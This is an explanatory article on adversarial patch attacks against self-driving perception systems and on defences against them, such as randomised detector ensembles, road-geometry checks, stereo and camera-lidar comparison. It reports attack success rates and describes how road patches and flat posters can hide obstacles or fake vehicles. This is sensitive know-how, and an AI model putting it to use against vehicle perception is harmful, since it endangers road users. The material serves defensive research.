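The random numbers also determine how the program rearranges the pixels within each 4 by 4 block of the image. This rearrangement disrupts the fine pattern of a patch, and each generated detector learns to detect objects in images rearranged in its own way. Changing only the weights lowered the success rate of a patch attack on stop signs from 70.5% to 61.3%, rearranging only the pixels lowered it to 49.8%, and doing both lowered it to 19.5%.

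The main version, AdROD-I, runs ten generated detectors on each frame. Keeping every box would recover many hidden objects but also add many false ones, so AdROD-I keeps only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5 and the less confident boxes on which the detectors disagree most. Strong disagreement suggests that a patch has hidden an object from some detectors but not others. AdROD-I then merges these boxes with the original detector's output. On unpatched COCO images, its mAP was 54.1%, compared with 56.2% for the original detector alone.

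### Weak attackers, strong attackers and nearby patterns

The weak attackers in these tests optimised their patches against the original detector and ignored the defence. The table compares AdROD-I with two earlier defences, ObjectSeeker and SAC (which erases suspected patches). The figures are attack success rates, where a success is a missed, mislabelled or badly located object.

| Target and pattern | No defence | SAC | ObjectSeeker | AdROD-I |
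|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8% | 72.8% | 65.1% | 19.5% |
| Person, rectangular | 68.5% | 63.5% | 52.4% | 17.2% |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3% | 64.4% | 91.3% | 24.7% |
| Traffic light, smaller pattern | 44.3% | 5.7% | 29.0% | 9.6% |
| Traffic light, wider pattern | 72.9% | 13.1% | 51.2% | 20.2% |

AdROD-I was the most consistent of the three. SAC did better on the traffic lights, where the patterns were square and noisy, but it did not lower the attack's success rate on stop signs.

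The traffic-light patterns are the most similar to road patches because Wu and colleagues describe them as near the target. They applied the patterns digitally to 505 frames, each with one attacked light. The results suggest that AdROD-I can also help when the pattern is beside the object. But each pattern targeted a known kind of object, and the study did not test road patches or groups of varied obstacles.

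The strong attackers knew everything about AdROD except the random numbers in use. They generated their own sample detectors and optimised one patch against several of them. Their best success rate on stop signs was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for the weak attacker. They did no better when they also tried to reduce disagreement between the detectors.

Optimising against ten sample detectors instead of two lowered the success rate to between 15.3% and 18.4%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of fooling many varied detectors with one patch. But an attacker with full knowledge could reuse the weak attacker's patch and reach 19.5%, so a rate below that means the optimisation failed to find the best available attack. The 25.7% success rate is the highest among the attacks tried, and a better optimiser might exceed it.

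### What earlier frames can reveal

AdROD-I processes only 5.4 frames per second on an embedded computer. AdROD-II saves time by running the original detector alone until a tracked object disappears abruptly. Normally, an object that drives away shrinks before it disappears. If it vanishes without shrinking and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II generates new detectors to look for it near its expected position. AdROD-II runs at 68.7 frames per second when it doesn't need to generate detectors, and averages 13.9 during an attack.

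In an outdoor test, a car approached a stop sign with a printed patch from 20 m away. The original detector failed in every frame between 8 and 4 m. Averaged over the approach, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. The improvement was smaller in a separate vehicle test at 20 km/h, where the success rate of one patch fell from 75.9% to 31.0% against AdROD-I and 34.5% against AdROD-II.

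Wu and colleagues also tested both versions in simulated driving, and the car never missed the stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the car using AdROD-II missed a stop on rare occasions because it had too few frames to track the sign and respond.

AdROD-II can only look for an object the detector has already found. If a patch is already effective when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van beside it, no track of the pedestrian exists, so the defence does not start. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest running the generated detectors periodically. The limitation matters particularly for an obstacle-independent patch, which can affect people who arrive after the patch is in view. Both versions address hiding attacks on 2D detectors but not depth errors or false vehicles.

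Measuring how far an object's top edge moves between frames could also help to expose false vehicles. The poster described earlier lies between 7 and 11 m from a camera 1.5 m above the road, and its far edge lines up with the top of a 55 cm board at its near edge. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, both appear 136 pixels below the horizon. After the car moves 2 m forward, the far edge of the poster appears 167 pixels below the horizon, but the top of a real board would appear 191 pixels below it. If the object isn't moving, this 24-pixel difference shows that the pattern is flat on the road.

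The calculation needs accurate data on the car's movement, and bumps can also shift the image. The AdvRoad tests did not include this kind of check, so it is unknown how reliably it would reject posters without rejecting low obstacles.

### How the network combines its inputs

Four fusion detectors resisted the road patch without added defences. Cheng and colleagues classify fusion designs by how they combine camera and lidar data. UVTR aligns camera and lidar features in small 3D cells, while TransFusion and DeepInteraction use attention to select relevant features. PointAugmenting adds image information to the lidar points before detection. The two BEVFusion models, which did not resist the patch, align the features on a top-down grid.

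The retrained BEVFusion-MIT became less sensitive away from objects even though it kept its top-down grid, so the grid alone does not explain the sensitivity. The choice of image network therefore matters even when the fusion method stays the same.

Cheng and colleagues define an area's sensitivity by the greatest effect that any pattern placed there could have:

$$S_A\propto\max_p\big[L_{\text{adv}}(x,l)-L_{\text{adv}}(x'_p,l)\big]$$

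Here $A$ is the area, $p$ is a pattern in it, $x$ is the original image, $x'_p$ is the image with the pattern, and $l$ is the unchanged lidar data. A lower $L_{\text{adv}}$ means a more successful attack. A designer could use this measure to choose between fusion methods. But finding the true maximum is difficult, and a failed search doesn't prove that an area is safe. The four resistant designs address attacks that hide objects using patterns on the road, but all remained vulnerable to patches on vehicles.

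*On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) found that accurate depth estimation improved robustness in camera-only detectors that rely on it. This makes sense because these detectors use depth to place image features on their top-down map, but the benefit might disappear if a road pattern made the depth estimates wrong.

The benefit the study found from clean earlier frames is also doubtful here. A patch on the road usually stays in view while the car approaches, so the recent frames would contain it too, just as they contained the SABER cylinders.

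### An obstacle that would have to stand below the road

Known road geometry provides a simple check on predicted distances. Suppose a camera is 1.5 m above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A pedestrian's feet appear 125 pixels below the horizon, which corresponds to a distance of

$$Z_{\text{contact}}=\frac{1000\times1.5}{125}=12\text{ m}$$

A road patch makes the depth network place the pedestrian at 30 m. If both the distance and the image were right, the height of the feet relative to the road would be

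$$h=1.5\left(1-\frac{30}{12}\right)=-2.25\text{ m}$$

The prediction puts the pedestrian's feet more than two metres below the road. A program could reject that prediction and use the 12 m estimate until another sensor provides better information.

The check has to allow for errors in the camera's angle. If the program's estimate of the horizon is wrong by one degree, the distance it calculates from the contact point could be anywhere from about 10.5 to 14 m. That still conflicts strongly with 30 m. But under simple scaling, AdvRM's average effect on MiDaS would make the pedestrian appear only 15.8 m away, and an angle error of about 1.7 degrees could explain the difference. For an obstacle 40 m away, even a one-degree error could put the estimate anywhere between 27 and 75 m.

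The road's shape matters too. If the road sloped down at 7.5% from directly in front of the car, the feet of a pedestrian 30 m away would appear at the same place in the image. A map with accurate road heights could remove this ambiguity, but a program that assumed a flat road would raise a false alarm.

The program also needs to find the pedestrian's feet. AdvRM's patch ends where the obstacle meets the road, so it might disturb the network that locates this point as well as the depth network. One pattern can mislead two networks, as the manhole cover did, so the check is more useful if it finds the contact point with a method the attacker did not optimise against.

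This check is much better at rejecting distances that are too large than ones that are too small. The manhole cover could make road 2.5 m away appear only 1.4 m away. The same formula would then place that point 0.66 m above the road, where a real object could be. A poster's false vehicle can also sit at the correct height on the road, so the program finds no contradiction.

Comparing an object with others nearby might help in those cases. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) checks for inconsistencies between overlapping regions of an object and between the positions and sizes of different objects. It detected false objects better when they overlapped real ones, and generally did better in scenes with more objects. A false car on an otherwise empty road is therefore hard to detect, because it overlaps nothing and a car is expected there.

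### A second camera

Two side-by-side cameras can measure distance from the shift between their images. In the earlier example, the pedestrian's shift is 45 pixels at 12 m and would be 18 pixels at 30 m. A road patch doesn't change the pedestrian's pixels in either image, so a program that matches those pixels directly should still find a shift of 45 pixels and reject the 30 m estimate.

Stereo could also expose a flat poster, which the contact check can't distinguish from an upright object. The poster's far edge, 11 m away, would shift by 49 pixels between the two camera images, whereas the top of an upright object 7 m away would shift by 77.

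Stereo depth measurement depends on matching the right points between the two images, but several shifts can fit equally well on a surface with a repeated pattern. If the pattern repeats every 27 pixels, a shift of 18 pixels matches as well as the correct shift of 45, so a surface 12 m away may appear to be 30 m away. The second image doesn't resolve the ambiguity because both cameras record the same pattern.

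*DepthVanish* (2025) demonstrates an attack on stereo depth estimation. Attacking with a road patch is harder, because the patch can't put a repeated pattern on the obstacle. A stereo network might still be vulnerable if it learns to use an object's surroundings when matching it between the two images. Testing this would require optimising a road patch against both camera images and measuring the stereo distance to nearby obstacles without patches.

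### Lidar, radar and the choice of rule

Lidar provides more independent evidence, since a flat print does not move the laser points from a pedestrian or create points at the height of a car. But the system has to compare the sensors' results, which BEVFusion does not do. Decision-level fusion, as in Baidu's Apollo, allows this comparison because it keeps the camera and lidar detections separate until the end.

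The rule for merging camera and lidar detections determines which attack goal the defence addresses. Suppose an attack makes the camera miss 70% of pedestrians or report a false vehicle in 60% of frames. The lidar misses 5% of pedestrians and reports a false vehicle in the same place in 1% of frames. If the sensors' errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False vehicles accepted |
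|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 70% | 60% |
| Accept an object from either sensor | 3.5% | 60.4% |
| Accept an object only if both report it | 71.5% | 0.6% |

Accepting a detection from either sensor protects against hiding attacks but lets in every false vehicle the camera reports, plus the few that only the lidar reports. Requiring both sensors to agree keeps out those false vehicles but leaves the system vulnerable to hiding attacks. A planner could use a graded response, slowing down when one sensor reports an obstacle and braking hard when both do. For attacks on depth, it could use the lidar distance whenever the camera and lidar distances differ by more than their normal error.

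Like lidar, radar measures distance directly, but adding it to a network is not certain to help either. In Zhou's tests of camera-radar fusion, changing only the images still caused severe errors. A separate radar result would allow the same comparison as a lidar result, provided the radar detected the obstacle reliably.

An attacker can also target the second sensor. Cheng and colleagues cite attacks that use lasers to create false lidar points, and others that use specially shaped objects to deceive camera and lidar together. These attacks require more equipment than a printed patch, so comparing sensors makes an attack harder without ruling it out. Cheng and colleagues tested their road patch on detectors that combine sensor data inside the network, so they didn't measure how much protection a separate comparison would provide.
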